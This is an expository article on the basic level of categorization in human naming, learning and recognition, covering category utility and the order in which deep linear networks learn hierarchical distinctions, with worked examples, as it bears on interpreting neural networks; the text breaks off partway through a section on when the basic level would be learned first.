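# Basic-level categories and the granularity of concepts in neural networks

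## The basic level in human naming, learning and recognition

The basic level is the level of generality at which people most readily name, learn and recognize things. Most people who see a terrier, for example, call it a "dog" rather than a "terrier" or an "animal". Psychologists call "animal" a superordinate category, "dog" a basic-level category and "terrier" a subordinate category. They call the preference for the middle level of such a hierarchy the basic-level advantage. They use "granularity" to mean how broad or narrow a category is.

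An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples to do things such as label photographs or continue a text. Researchers usually explain what a network has learned in terms of human categories. They report that some part of it responds to dogs, or that it labelled a picture "terrier" because of the shape of the ears. Each time, they have to choose how specific a category to use. The basic level, which is the level people favour, is a natural default if networks favour it too. Otherwise, the familiar word may misdescribe the network. Comparing networks with people requires first establishing what people do, and the evidence on that is less tidy than the usual summary suggests.

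### Twelve experiments at Berkeley

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, introduced the term and provided most of the early evidence. They observed that attributes are correlated. For example, creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually do not. Narrow categories let people predict more about a thing from its name, but also require them to make distinctions that may not matter for their purpose. Rosch and colleagues described the basic level as a compromise, the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. Later researchers expressed this idea in formulas.

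To locate the basic level, the Berkeley group gave 200 students the names of objects from nine hierarchies, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and asked them to list each object's attributes in 90 seconds. Twenty students saw each name. An attribute counted if at least six of them listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The corrected list for furniture was empty. Its basic-level members (chair, table, lamp) had 7.0 attributes on average, and subordinates such as kitchen chair had 7.8. The corresponding figures for tools were 3, 8.7 and 9.2. In both hierarchies, most of the attributes were added at the basic level, as in the step from "tool" to "hammer", and the step down to subordinates such as "claw hammer" added less than one on average.

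Body movements followed the same pattern. Students described how they move when they use each object, and the researchers counted the movements that at least four of 20 students mentioned at the same point in the same activity. The researchers counted one shared movement for furniture as a whole, an average of 11.7 for basic-level categories of furniture, and an average of 12.3 for subordinate categories.

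To compare shapes, the researchers traced the outlines of photographed objects from 16 basic-level categories, such as dogs, and scaled them to equal area. They then laid one outline over another and divided the area the two shared by the area they did not. In 15 of the 16 categories, outlines overlapped more within the category than with other members of the same superordinate. Outlines within a subordinate category overlapped more still, but the gain was much smaller. The researchers also drew the average of two outlines and asked students to identify it. When both outlines came from one basic-level category, students named 25 of 32 averages correctly. When the outlines came from different categories, such as a chair and a bed, students did no better than chance at picking the superordinate unless they could still make out one of the two objects.

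Rosch and colleagues expected categories such as oak, trout and sparrow to be basic, and had entered them as such, because anthropologists had found that folk names for plants and animals cluster at that level. Their Californian students instead treated tree, fish and bird as basic. The researchers remark that their culture knows mammals better than other animals and names them more finely, which would explain why "dog" fits the same pattern one step lower in zoological classification.

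The remaining experiments tested how people use these categories, and free naming gave the most lopsided result. Students wrote names under colour pictures of 54 objects, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names were at the basic level. One packet held all 54 pictures, including two kinds of chair and two kinds of hammer, so only a subordinate name would distinguish each picture from its neighbour. Even for that packet, 530 of 540 names were basic. Ignorance of the other names does not explain this preference, because a separate group made no errors in judging the superordinate names and few on the subordinate names of artefacts. Word frequency does not explain it either, because the superordinate word was more common in written English in nine of 15 comparisons.

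In a recognition test, 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. When the name was correct, they responded fastest at the basic level (535 milliseconds), followed by the superordinate level (591) and the subordinate level (659). In another test, students had to say which side of a card a heavily masked object was on. They were correct 90 percent of the time after hearing the object's basic-level name and 88 percent after hearing its subordinate name. After hearing its superordinate name, they were correct 69 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 81 percent they reached without a name.

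The researchers showed children three pictures and asked for the two "that are the same kind of thing". Three-year-olds chose correctly 99 percent of the time when the matching pair shared a basic-level category, such as two cats or two cars, but 55 percent of the time when the pair shared only a superordinate, such as a car and a train. Four-year-olds matched the superordinate pairs correctly 96 percent of the time. Almost all the nouns in the early speech of Sarah, a closely recorded child, were basic-level. Four informants reported that American Sign Language had established signs for 90 percent of the study's basic-level artefact categories, 33 percent of the superordinates and 8 percent of the subordinates.

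In the counts of attributes and movements, the overlap of outlines and the masked-picture test, the subordinate level does about as well as the basic level or slightly better. The basic level stands out on these measures because the gains nearly stop there. It ranks above both neighbouring levels only in naming, verification speed and the vocabulary of sign language. Anyone looking for a basic level in a new system therefore has to decide whether to look for a peak or for the point where gains level off.

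In the verification test, every false name came from a different superordinate, so a student looking at a chair might have to reject "apple" but never "table". In the children's test, the odd picture out also came from the other superordinate, as with two cats and a car. No trial showed two cats with a dog, so a child who could tell animals from vehicles and nothing finer would still have paired the cats. The 99 percent result therefore shows only that small children find two cats more alike than a cat and a car.

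### Experts, penguins and toddlers

One of the Berkeley subjects, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for particular types of plane than other students did, and he pictured planes from underneath, engines first. Rosch and colleagues guessed that knowledge could change which level is basic, but left that question for others to study.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices for the other group's subject, which largely controls for differences between the people. Outside their field, the experts listed many more new features for "bird" or "dog" than for particular kinds, as Berkeley students had in earlier studies. Within their field, they listed almost as many new features for "robin" or "beagle" as for the basic-level category.

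When asked to name pictures quickly, the experts also used subordinate names more often in their own field (57 percent of the time) than outside it (21 percent). Within their own fields, bird experts used subordinate names on 74 percent of trials and dog experts on 40 percent. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this difference to the two groups' activities. Birdwatching consists largely of identifying kinds of birds, while a dog expert typically breeds, trains or grooms one or two breeds.

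Verification times, in milliseconds for correct names, show the change most plainly:

| Who judged what | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In their own field, both groups verified "beagle" or "robin" about as fast as "dog" or "bird". The experimenters had made the lower level easier by showing everyone the list of animals beforehand and choosing false names from visibly different breeds or species. Still, novices under the same conditions were about 90 milliseconds slower at the lower level.

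Tanaka and Taylor argue that the basic level, defined structurally, stays the same with expertise. "Dog" is still the most inclusive level at which the animals share an overall shape, for experts as for anyone else, but experts can reach the level below it more quickly. They also suggest that such expertise is common but uneven. Someone who lives with a collie, for example, may say "collie" for that breed and "dog" for all the rest. They cite fieldwork among the Tzeltal Maya, where children learn the names of particular plants before the more inclusive words that American students treat as basic.

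Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn showed in 1984 that even non-experts name and classify atypical members of a category at a lower level than typical ones. People identify a penguin as a "penguin" before they identify it as a "bird", and a racing car as a "racing car" before a "car". Jolicoeur and his colleagues called the level at which recognition first makes contact with stored knowledge the entry point. It is the basic level for a robin but a lower level for a penguin. Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell proposed that people reach a category quickly when it is both informative and distinct from its rivals. "Animal" is distinct but uninformative, "robin" is informative but similar to "sparrow", and "bird" does reasonably well on both counts. "Penguin" is both informative and distinct, because penguins look so unlike other birds. The proposal also covers experts, since "robin"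 becomes distinct for someone who has learned a dozen marks of a robin.

There is also evidence that the basic level does not come first in childhood. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, point to work by Jean Mandler and colleagues with children between 18 and 30 months old. These toddlers had formed broad categories of animals and vehicles without clearly separating the basic-level kinds inside them. That fits the Berkeley data better than it first seems to, given that the three-year-olds never had to keep a dog apart from a cat. The two research programmes measured different abilities: grouping things that look alike, and splitting things that belong to one broad kind. Names are a third matter, and there the evidence for the basic level in early speech stands, at least for English. (Parents also mostly use basic-level words to children, which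 Rosch and colleagues counted in their own favour.)

### Spotting the animal before the bird

The most direct challenge to the order of recognition came from very fast tasks. Macé and colleagues flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds and told people to lift a finger from a pad within one second if the scene contained a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others it was only birds or only dogs. No participant saw the same photograph twice, but the same photographs were used in both kinds of block for different participants.

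People took 394 milliseconds on average to respond to animals and 434 to respond to birds. In the experiment with dogs, they took 386 milliseconds for animals and 452 for dogs. Responses to birds and dogs were slower across the whole distribution, including the very fastest ones. Accuracy on these targets was also slightly lower, so participants had not simply slowed down to be more careful. Between 90 and 95 percent of the false alarms in the bird and dog blocks came from pictures of other animals. People looking for dogs, for example, responded to foxes, wolves and bears.

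This result seems to conflict with Rosch's verification times, which were more than 50 milliseconds faster at the basic level. Macé and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of words. Nearly all earlier studies had people match a picture to a name or name it themselves, and responses commonly took 600 milliseconds or more. By then a detailed visual representation is ready, and "dog" is a more practised word for what they see than "animal". *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* confirms that the strongest evidence for a basic-level advantage in categorization comes from tasks that present a label and then a picture.

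Their second experiment, though, suggests more simply that people need the extra time for "dog" to rule out other animals. The experiment kept dogs as the target and varied the other pictures. Responses to dogs took 459 milliseconds when half of the non-targets were other animals and 478 when all of them were. When none were, responses took 391 milliseconds, as fast as the 395 for "any animal", because people can then identify a dog just by recognizing an animal. Rosch's students were in a similar position, since they only had to reject names from another superordinate category. The broad level therefore could not show an advantage, and the familiarity of the basic-level word could determine which level was fastest.

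There is a similar debate about scenes. Loschky and Larson (2010), in *The natural/man-made distinction is made before basic-level distinctions in scene gist processing*, concluded that people make the broad distinction first. The usual interpretation of such results is that the visual system works from coarse to fine, finishing the broad decision before the narrower one. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015), in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, tested a rival explanation, that the speed of a decision depends on how easy the particular images are to tell apart, regardless of the level of their labels.

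They reduced each grey-scale photograph to 512 numbers that record the strength of edges of different sizes and orientations in each part of the image, but not what any object is. For a given task, such as natural against man-made, they trained a simple classifier to draw a boundary between the two sets. The farther an image is from the boundary, the easier it is to classify for that task. They called this ease discriminability and estimated it from how often classifiers that had not trained on an image got it right. Eight people then sorted images as natural or man-made after a seven-millisecond glimpse. All eight were faster and more accurate on images with higher discriminability.

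Sofer and colleagues tested the role of discriminability by using it to choose pictures. Twenty-four people did a superordinate task (man-made or natural) and a basic-level task (forest or other natural scene). Half of them saw scene types that should make the superordinate task easy and the basic-level task hard. The other half saw scene types that should do the reverse, including icebergs and deserts, which are easy to tell from forests. Sensitivity, a score on which zero means guessing, was higher for the superordinate task in the first group (2.31 against 1.44) and for the basic-level task in the second (2.28 against 1.85). People were also faster on the superordinate task in the first group (356 against 364 milliseconds) and on the basic-level task in the second (357 against 376).

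A fixed order of processing, from broad categories to narrow ones, cannot produce that reversal. The superordinate advantage still holds for ordinary pictures, but the experiment explains it by the pictures themselves, since animals generally look more different from vehicles than dogs do from foxes. The experiment does not explain the naming results, because differences in edges cannot account for why people say "dog" when they have as much time as they want.

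In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) recorded the brain activity of 20 people as they looked at photographs of birds, other animals and vehicles. In some blocks people answered "animal or not?" and in others "bird or not?". They were faster and more accurate on the animal question, as in earlier work. They did worse on the bird question only when the photograph showed an animal, whether or not it was a bird. They rejected vehicles just as quickly in both tasks, and more accurately when the question was about birds.

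Poncet and colleagues also recorded electrical activity at the scalp and trained classifiers to identify from it which kind of picture a person had seen. During the animal task, the classifiers could barely separate birds from other animals at any moment. During the bird task, they could do so from about 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The difference between the two tasks became reliable at about 245 milliseconds. The classifiers separated non-bird animals from vehicles equally well in both tasks. So how distinctly the brain represents two categories depends partly on what the person is trying to do, at least when the categories are similar.

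Greene and Rohan (2025) concluded instead, in *The brain prioritizes the basic level of object category abstraction*, that the basic level has priority. They recorded the same kind of signal while people viewed 1,080 objects with names at three levels (clothing, coat, parka). Participants attended to basic-level categories in some sessions and subordinate ones in others, but never made superordinate judgments. The result is therefore better evidence for comparing "coat" with "parka" than "coat" with "clothing", and it does not contradict the faster responses to "animal".

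### What the advantage could mean in a network

To study these effects in a network, researchers need a hierarchy of categories and examples of each. Most take the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English word senses that links nouns to broader ones, called hypernyms, and narrower ones, called hyponyms. For example, "terrier" is below "hunting dog", which is below "dog", and "animal" is several steps above "dog". WordNet does not mark which level is basic, so someone has to decide.

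The examples often come from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs whose classes come from WordNet. The version most researchers train on has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds but no general "dog" class.

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The list gives a picture's position, as coordinates do on a map, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Pictures with similar lists lie close together.

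The claim that a network has a basic-level advantage could refer to naming preference, where a model that produces words calls a terrier a dog when free to call it anything. It could refer to the order of learning, where the network learns to tell dogs from cats before it can tell animals from vehicles or terriers from spaniels. It could refer to recognition accuracy, where the network answers "is this a dog?" correctly more often than "is this an animal?" or "is this a terrier?". Or it could refer to separation in activations, where pictures of dogs form a tighter and more isolated cluster than pictures of animals or of terriers do.

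None of these implies the others. A classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes has no output for "dog", so it cannot show a preference for that name, but its activations may still group all the breeds together. Tanaka and Taylor's bird experts preferred the narrow name but were no faster to verify it. Raw accuracy favours the broad level even before the network has learned anything, because a guess between two broad categories is right half the time and a guess among a hundred breeds is right one time in a hundred. Accuracy at any level also depends on which alternatives the tester includes, as the example of foxes and icebergs showed.

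The choice among these meanings matters for concept-based explanation, which accounts for a network's output in terms of categories or properties that a person can understand ("it detected a dog with a wiry coat") instead of single pixels or weights. An explanation might use the word "dog" because people prefer that name and will understand it at once, or because the network's activations for dogs are separate from its activations for other things. An explanation can meet either condition without meeting the other.

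## Formulas that predict which level is basic

Rosch and colleagues described the basic level as a compromise between breadth and shared attributes. A formula for this compromise would let researchers calculate the basic level from a table of items and their features, without asking anyone to name a picture. They could also apply it to a network's training data. Psychologists have proposed several formulas, all of which start from how often the members of each category have each feature.

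### Cue validity and its opposite

The cue validity of a feature f for a category c is P(c | f), the probability that a thing with the feature belongs to the category. Wings have high cue validity for "bird" because most things with wings are birds. Rosch and colleagues claimed that basic categories have the highest cue validity.

Gregory Murphy showed in 1982 that cue validity cannot single out a level in the middle, because it never falls as categories get broader. Every bird with wings is also an animal with wings, so a winged thing is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same is true of any feature and any pair of categories in which one contains the other. Corter and Gluck (1992) repeat this argument in *Explaining Basic Categories*.

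Category validity is the reverse probability, P(f | c), that a member of the category has the feature. It is generally highest at the narrowest level, because members of narrow categories vary least. For example, a robin is more likely to fly than a bird chosen at random, which might be a penguin. Gregory Jones suggested in 1983 that the basic level maximizes the product of P(c | f) and P(f | c), which he called collocation. This product can peak at an intermediate level, but Corter and Gluck saw no reason why people should care about a product in particular.

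### Category utility

In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, Gluck and Corter (1985) instead based their measure on how categories help people predict features. For example, someone who hears that an animal is a dog can guess that it barks. Their measure, category utility, is how much knowing an item's category improves guesses about its features, weighted by how common the category is.

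To derive it, imagine a person guessing whether an unseen item has a feature. The person knows only P(f), the share of all items that have it. In experiments on probability learning, people tend to guess an outcome about as often as it occurs, so this person guesses that the feature is present with probability P(f). The feature really is present with probability P(f), and the guess is independent of that, so the person correctly guesses its presence with probability P(f)². If the person learns that the item belongs to category c, the same reasoning gives P(f | c)². The gain is the difference between the two, and it is available only when the item does belong to c, which happens with probability P(c). Adding up the gains for all the features gives

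CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

The factor P(c) favours broad categories, because their names apply more often. The term P(f | c)² favours categories whose members are alike. Subtracting P(f)² removes the credit for features that are common everywhere. Corter and Gluck give the example of tabloids, which they suppose make up a third of newspapers. All newspapers use black ink, so the ink adds nothing. Pictures appear on the front of 90 percent of tabloids and 60 percent of all newspapers, which adds 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. Multiplying this by one third gives "tabloid" a category utility of 0.15.

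### Eight items, worked through

This example uses eight equally likely items: a terrier, a spaniel, a robin, a sparrow, a taxi, a racing car, a canoe and a ferry. They form two superordinate categories (animals and vehicles), four basic ones (dogs, birds, cars and boats) and eight subordinate ones with one item each. Each superordinate category has one feature of its own, each basic category has four and each subordinate category has one. That makes 26 features, and each item has six of them.

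For "dog", the calculation runs as follows.

- All dogs have the animal feature, and half of all items do, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. No dog has the vehicle feature, which gives 0 − 1/4 = −0.25. Together they add 0.5.
- Each of the four dog features gives 1 − 1/16, and each of the 12 features of birds, cars and boats gives −1/16. Together they add 3.
- The terrier and spaniel features each give 1/4 − 1/64, and the other six subordinate features each give −1/64. Together they add 0.375.

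The sum is 3.875. A quarter of the items are dogs, so the category utility of "dog" is about 0.97. The same steps give the values for the other levels:

| Contribution | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Basic features | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Subordinate features | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Sum | 1.625 | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| P(c) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
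| Category utility | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The basic level scores highest. But Jones's product, summed over the features, is 6 for the superordinate level and 5.5 and 3.25 for the other two, so it predicts that the superordinate level is basic.

Each number in the row of sums is how many extra features, out of an item's six, a person would guess correctly after hearing its category at that level. The sums are largest for subordinates. They rise by 2.25 from the superordinate to the basic level and by only 0.5 from there to the subordinate level, the same levelling-off as in the Berkeley attribute counts. The peak appears only after the sums are multiplied by P(c). The guessing game assumes that a person has one category and hears nothing about items outside it, so category utility measures the value of a single word. Someone who could have a complete vocabulary at one level, with no added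 burden, would do best with the narrowest categories.

The level with the highest utility can also change. Suppose an expert learns more features of every subordinate category. If each has four features of its own, as many as each basic category has, the utilities are 1.0, 1.25 and 0.88 from the broadest level to the narrowest. The subordinate level's utility is now closer to the basic level's but still lower. It becomes the highest only when each subordinate category has more than 28 features of its own, which seems a lot even for an expert.

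A narrower context has a much larger effect. If the only items are the four animals, "animal" has no utility, because it distinguishes nothing, and subordinates overtake the basic level once they have more than eight features each. If the only items are dogs, "dog" also has no utility, and a single feature is enough to put "terrier" ahead. On this formula, experts would favour narrow names partly because they know a lot and partly because they spend their time among things of one kind. With four features per subordinate and the four animals as the only items, the basic level scores 1.5 and the subordinate level 1.25. This loosely resembles Tanaka and Taylor's results, in which the two levels were nearly equal for experts.

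### Counting in bits

Category utility also has a version based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A feature that half the items have carries one bit of uncertainty, and a feature that all or none of them have carries zero. In general, the uncertainty is −Σ P log₂ P, summed over the possible outcomes (here, "has it" and "lacks it"). The informational utility of a category is P(c) times the drop in uncertainty about the features when a person learns that an item belongs to the category.

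For the eight items, this version gives 4.04 bits for a superordinate category, 4.33 for a basic one and 2.42 for a subordinate one, so it ranks the levels in the same order. Corter and Gluck explain that the two versions nearly always agree because the guessing score and the negative of uncertainty behave alike. Both are lowest when the possible values of a feature are equally likely and highest when one value is certain, and their curves have almost the same shape in between.

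A related quantity, mutual information, measures how much information a whole set of categories provides about the features. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, propose that people learn the categories that maximize it. They built this idea into Cobweb, a 1987 program that sorts examples one by one into a hierarchy and can add, merge or split categories, and tested it on the materials of classic experiments. In one experiment, people had learned to sort descriptions of fictional individuals into two clubs. Cobweb, like the people, was most accurate on the typical member of each club, even though that member was not in its training examples. Overall, Cobweb matched human judgments at least as well as older models did. These experiments taught people categories at a single level, so they support the general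 idea that people learn informative categories but don't test which level people prefer.

### Tests of the predictions

Corter and Gluck first applied category utility to the attributes that Rosch's students had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. Each hierarchy had three basic categories, and all nine had higher utility than the categories above and below them. Collocation wrongly predicted that the superordinate was basic in seven of the nine cases.

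Half of that success was guaranteed because the calculation for fruit included only fruit, which gave "fruit" a utility of zero, just as "animal" has a utility of zero when all the items are animals. Corter and Gluck recognized this problem and invented a contrasting superordinate for each hierarchy that shared no features with the original. The basic level then had the highest utility in only five of nine cases, and in none of the three for fruit. When they let the contrasting category share two of the features of fruit, "apple" and "peach" again had the highest utility.

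Laboratory categories provide a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides which features exist and people learn all the names from scratch. In 1982, Murphy and Edward Smith taught people a hierarchy of 16 drawings of imaginary tools. In 1983, Joachim Hoffmann and C. Ziessler taught three hierarchies of abstract figures, designed so that a different level would be basic in each. Both teams then measured how quickly people verified the names. The table lists the fastest level and the utilities that Corter and Gluck calculated.

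| Hierarchy | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Fastest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary tools | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 | Middle |
| Figures, set 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Broad |
| Figures, set 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Middle |
| Figures, set 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | Narrow |

Apart from a tie in set 1, the formula correctly predicted the fastest level every time, even when that level was not the middle one. It predicted the order of the other levels less well. People verified the narrow names of tools in 723 milliseconds and the broad ones in 879, but the utilities of those two levels are almost equal.

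Gosselin and Schyns (2000), in *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, found a more serious gap between category utility's predictions and people's performance. They built objects from chains of simple solid shapes. In one hierarchy, a single shape identified each narrow category, but people had to check two shapes to identify a broad one, because other broad categories used the same shapes in different pairs. People verified the narrow names in 948 milliseconds and the broad ones in 1,240. Category utility predicted the opposite, scoring the narrow categories 0.25 and the broad ones 0.33, because it adds up features one at a time and does not account for the need to check two of them.

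Gosselin and Schyns proposed a rival measure, SLIP, based on how many features a person must check and how easy each check is. SLIP predicted all seven patterns of response times in their three experiments, while category utility predicted four. However, they had designed the experiments around SLIP's two factors, which favored it. They also point out a weakness in the earlier evidence. In a set of 22 published experiments, a model that ignored the features and always ranked the middle level fastest, then the broad, then the narrow would be right 58 percent of the time.

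### Other explanations

Some researchers think the kind of feature matters as well as the number. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, parts, and categories*, give parts, such as legs and handles, a special role in determining the basic level. Parts also largely determine an object's shape, which would fit Rosch's results with outlines. Their account is compatible with category utility if parts supply many of the features that basic categories have and their superordinates lack. The two accounts differ when the useful features are not parts.

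People may instead favour basic-level words simply because the words are short and familiar. Corter and Gluck argue the reverse, that words for informative categories become short and familiar because speakers keep and reuse them. The laboratory studies partly support this view, since people showed a preferred level even among names they had only just learned. Familiarity could still add to the advantage of an everyday word.

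More recently, van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023), in *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, measured how similarly people experience a category and its member through the senses and the body, rather than using lists of features. This similarity predicted the speed and accuracy of verification at least as well as the division into three levels did.

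*A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* turns this account into a simulation with two parts. One is a network of 40,000 words, linked according to how often they occur near each other in film and television subtitles. The other is a space of nearly 40,000 concepts, positioned by people's ratings of how strongly they experience each one through six senses and five parts of the body. To simulate a trial, the researchers activate a category name such as "dog", let the activation spread to its neighbours in both parts, and then activate the pictured object, such as a Labrador. The model classifies the Labrador as a dog if the Labrador's total activation passes a threshold.

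On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.80 with basic names and 0.63 with superordinate names, although nothing in it represents levels. With new items and unchanged settings, it scored 0.91 with basic names and 0.83 with superordinate names. The basic-level advantage on those items depended on the word network, since the sensory ratings alone gave 0.71 and 0.72. The researchers left out subordinate names because the model represents a picture of a Labrador by the concept "Labrador", which would have matched the name automatically. The simulation therefore explains the advantage of "dog" over "animal", but not its advantage over "Labrador".

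### Which features to count

The main objection to all the feature-based formulas is that their results depend on which features the researcher counts. In the eight-item example, adding two features to each superordinate category, such as breathing and growing for animals, moves the peak to the superordinate level, which then has a utility of 1.31, compared with 1.22 for the basic level. Someone listing the attributes of a dog could easily leave out that it breathes. Splitting "has fur" into fur on the back and fur on the belly would also change the result, though nothing about dogs would have changed.

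In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch listed the nature of attributes and the effect of context among the unsolved problems of her own account. Using attributes to explain the basic level also risks being circular, because some attributes make sense only once the category is known. "Large", for example, means a different size for a cup than for a piano. If people already think of things as cups and pianos when they list attributes, the lists may get some of their structure from the basic level they are supposed to explain.

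Corter and Gluck concede that people may need prior theories about a subject to decide which features are relevant, but suggest that the statistics apply once those features are chosen. They also note that the formula could give more weight to conspicuous features, although this requires another choice by the researcher. Their best reply is the laboratory evidence that people learn associations between features and categories even when they have no theory of why the two go together.

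The linguistic-sensorimotor model avoids lists of attributes, but its 11 dimensions of experience also had to be chosen. This problem is easier to manage in neural networks, because a researcher can calculate how informative each level is directly from a network's training data or activations. The researcher still has to choose the dataset and the layer, but others can repeat the calculation with different choices and check whether the same level is still the most informative.

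## Why gradient descent learns broad distinctions first

Category utility measures how useful a category is to someone who already has it, not the order in which a learner acquires categories. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) by small amounts in the direction that reduces its errors. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the whole course of this learning exactly for one very simple kind of network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. On data with an ordinary hierarchy, their network learns broad distinctions first and finer ones later, a pattern known as progressive differentiation. The same mathematics gives the condition under which the network would learn the basic level first.

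### Two matrices and a set of modes

The network is given an item and must produce the item's features. In the simplest version, the input has one unit per item, so "terrier" switches on one unit and leaves the rest off. A first matrix of weights, W¹, turns this input x into activations in a middle layer, and a second matrix, W², turns those activations into a predicted value for every feature. The output is W²W¹x. Researchers call such a network deep because it has more than one layer of weights, and linear because it only multiplies and adds. A single matrix could compute anything the two compute together, so the second matrix matters only because it changes how the network learns.

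When learning is gradual, many examples go by before the weights change much, so individual examples have little influence. What drives learning is the table of correlations between inputs and outputs, which has a row for each feature and a column for each item. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simpler patterns, or modes:

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

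In each mode, v places every item along a distinction, u shows which features go with each end, and the singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. Saxe and colleagues use a small example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode has positive values for the two animals and "can move" and negative values for the two plants. A weaker mode separates the canary from the salmon and does not involve the plants.

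If the initial weights are small, the modes grow almost independently of one another. Let c be the strength with which W¹ carries a mode from the input to the middle layer, and d the strength with which W² carries it on to the output. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ sets the unit of time and s − cd is the error that remains. The first layer's change is multiplied by d because the error reaches it through the second layer. The second layer's change is multiplied by c because it can use only the signal that the first layer passes on. If c and d start out about equal, they stay that way, and the mode's overall strength a = cd follows

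τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is very slow while a is tiny, speeds up as a increases, and levels off as a approaches s. The result is an S-shaped, or sigmoidal, curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. If a mode starts at a small strength ε and counts as learned once it is within ε of s, the time it takes is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The logarithm varies little, so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long.

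A shallow network, with only one matrix, learns all its modes at about the same time. Its modes follow τ db/dt = s − b, with no multiplication by the current strength, so every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time. The learning time is τ ln(s/ε), without the division by s.

### Animals before dogs

The eight-item dataset used above to illustrate category utility shows what this means for a hierarchy. The similarity of two items is the product of their values on each feature, summed over the features. For features that are either present or absent, this is the number of features both items have. The terrier has a similarity of 6 with itself, 5 with the spaniel, 1 with each bird and 0 with each vehicle.

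The eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all pairs of items are the squares of the singular values. For an evenly branching hierarchy, Saxe and colleagues find them by adding up one item's similarity to every member of its category, including itself, and subtracting its total similarity to the members of a sibling category.

- Animals against vehicles: (6 + 5 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 13
- Dogs against birds, or cars against boats: (6 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 9
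- Terrier against spaniel, and so on: 6 − 5 = 1

With ε set to 0.001, the learning times in units of τ are as follows.

| Contrast | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 13 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Basic | 9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Subordinate | 1 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deep network learns to separate animals from vehicles first, dogs from birds soon afterwards, and terriers from spaniels much later. Before it separates dogs from birds, it predicts the average features of an animal for the terrier, with every dog feature and every bird feature at half strength. It has these averages because another mode, which treats all eight items alike, also has an eigenvalue of 13. At this stage, the terrier and the robin have nearly the same activations in the middle layer. Once the dog–bird mode grows, their activations separate and the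 network stops predicting wings for the terrier.

In Saxe and colleagues' example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly likewise rises for a while and then falls. They compare this to the false beliefs of young children, such as that worms have bones. A shallow network shows no such rise and fall, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

Category utility was highest at the basic level for these same eight items, whereas gradient descent learns the superordinate contrast first, although both calculations use the same quantities. Dividing the eigenvalues by the number of items gives 1.625 for the superordinate contrast, 1.125 for each of the two basic contrasts and 0.125 for each of the four subordinate ones. The running totals from the top of the hierarchy are 1.625, 3.875 and 4.375, which are the sums of extra features guessed correctly in the category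 utility calculation. The category utility of "dog" includes everything the word conveys, including that the thing is an animal, multiplied by how often the word applies. Gradient descent learns each contrast separately. The two basic contrasts together account for more of the data than the superordinate contrast does, but each involves only four items and is weaker by itself. So "dog" can be the most useful single word for a dataset from which a network first learns to tell animals from vehicles.

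Saxe and colleagues showed that the same order holds for data generated by a family tree. Each feature starts with a random value at the top and has a small chance of flipping at every branch on the way down, so items on nearby branches end up similar, as related species do. The singular values of such data always get smaller towards the bottom of the tree. If every category splits into the same number of subcategories, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

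### When the basic level would come first

Psychologists have long described some categories as more coherent than others. Dogs, for instance, seem to belong together more than blue things do. Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as the singular value of the mode that distinguishes it, so their network necessarily learns more coherent categories faster. This definition depends on the whole dataset. In one example, they add a single feature, perhaps "brightly coloured", to the canary and the rose. The finer modes then group the salmon with the oak, even though their own features have not changed.

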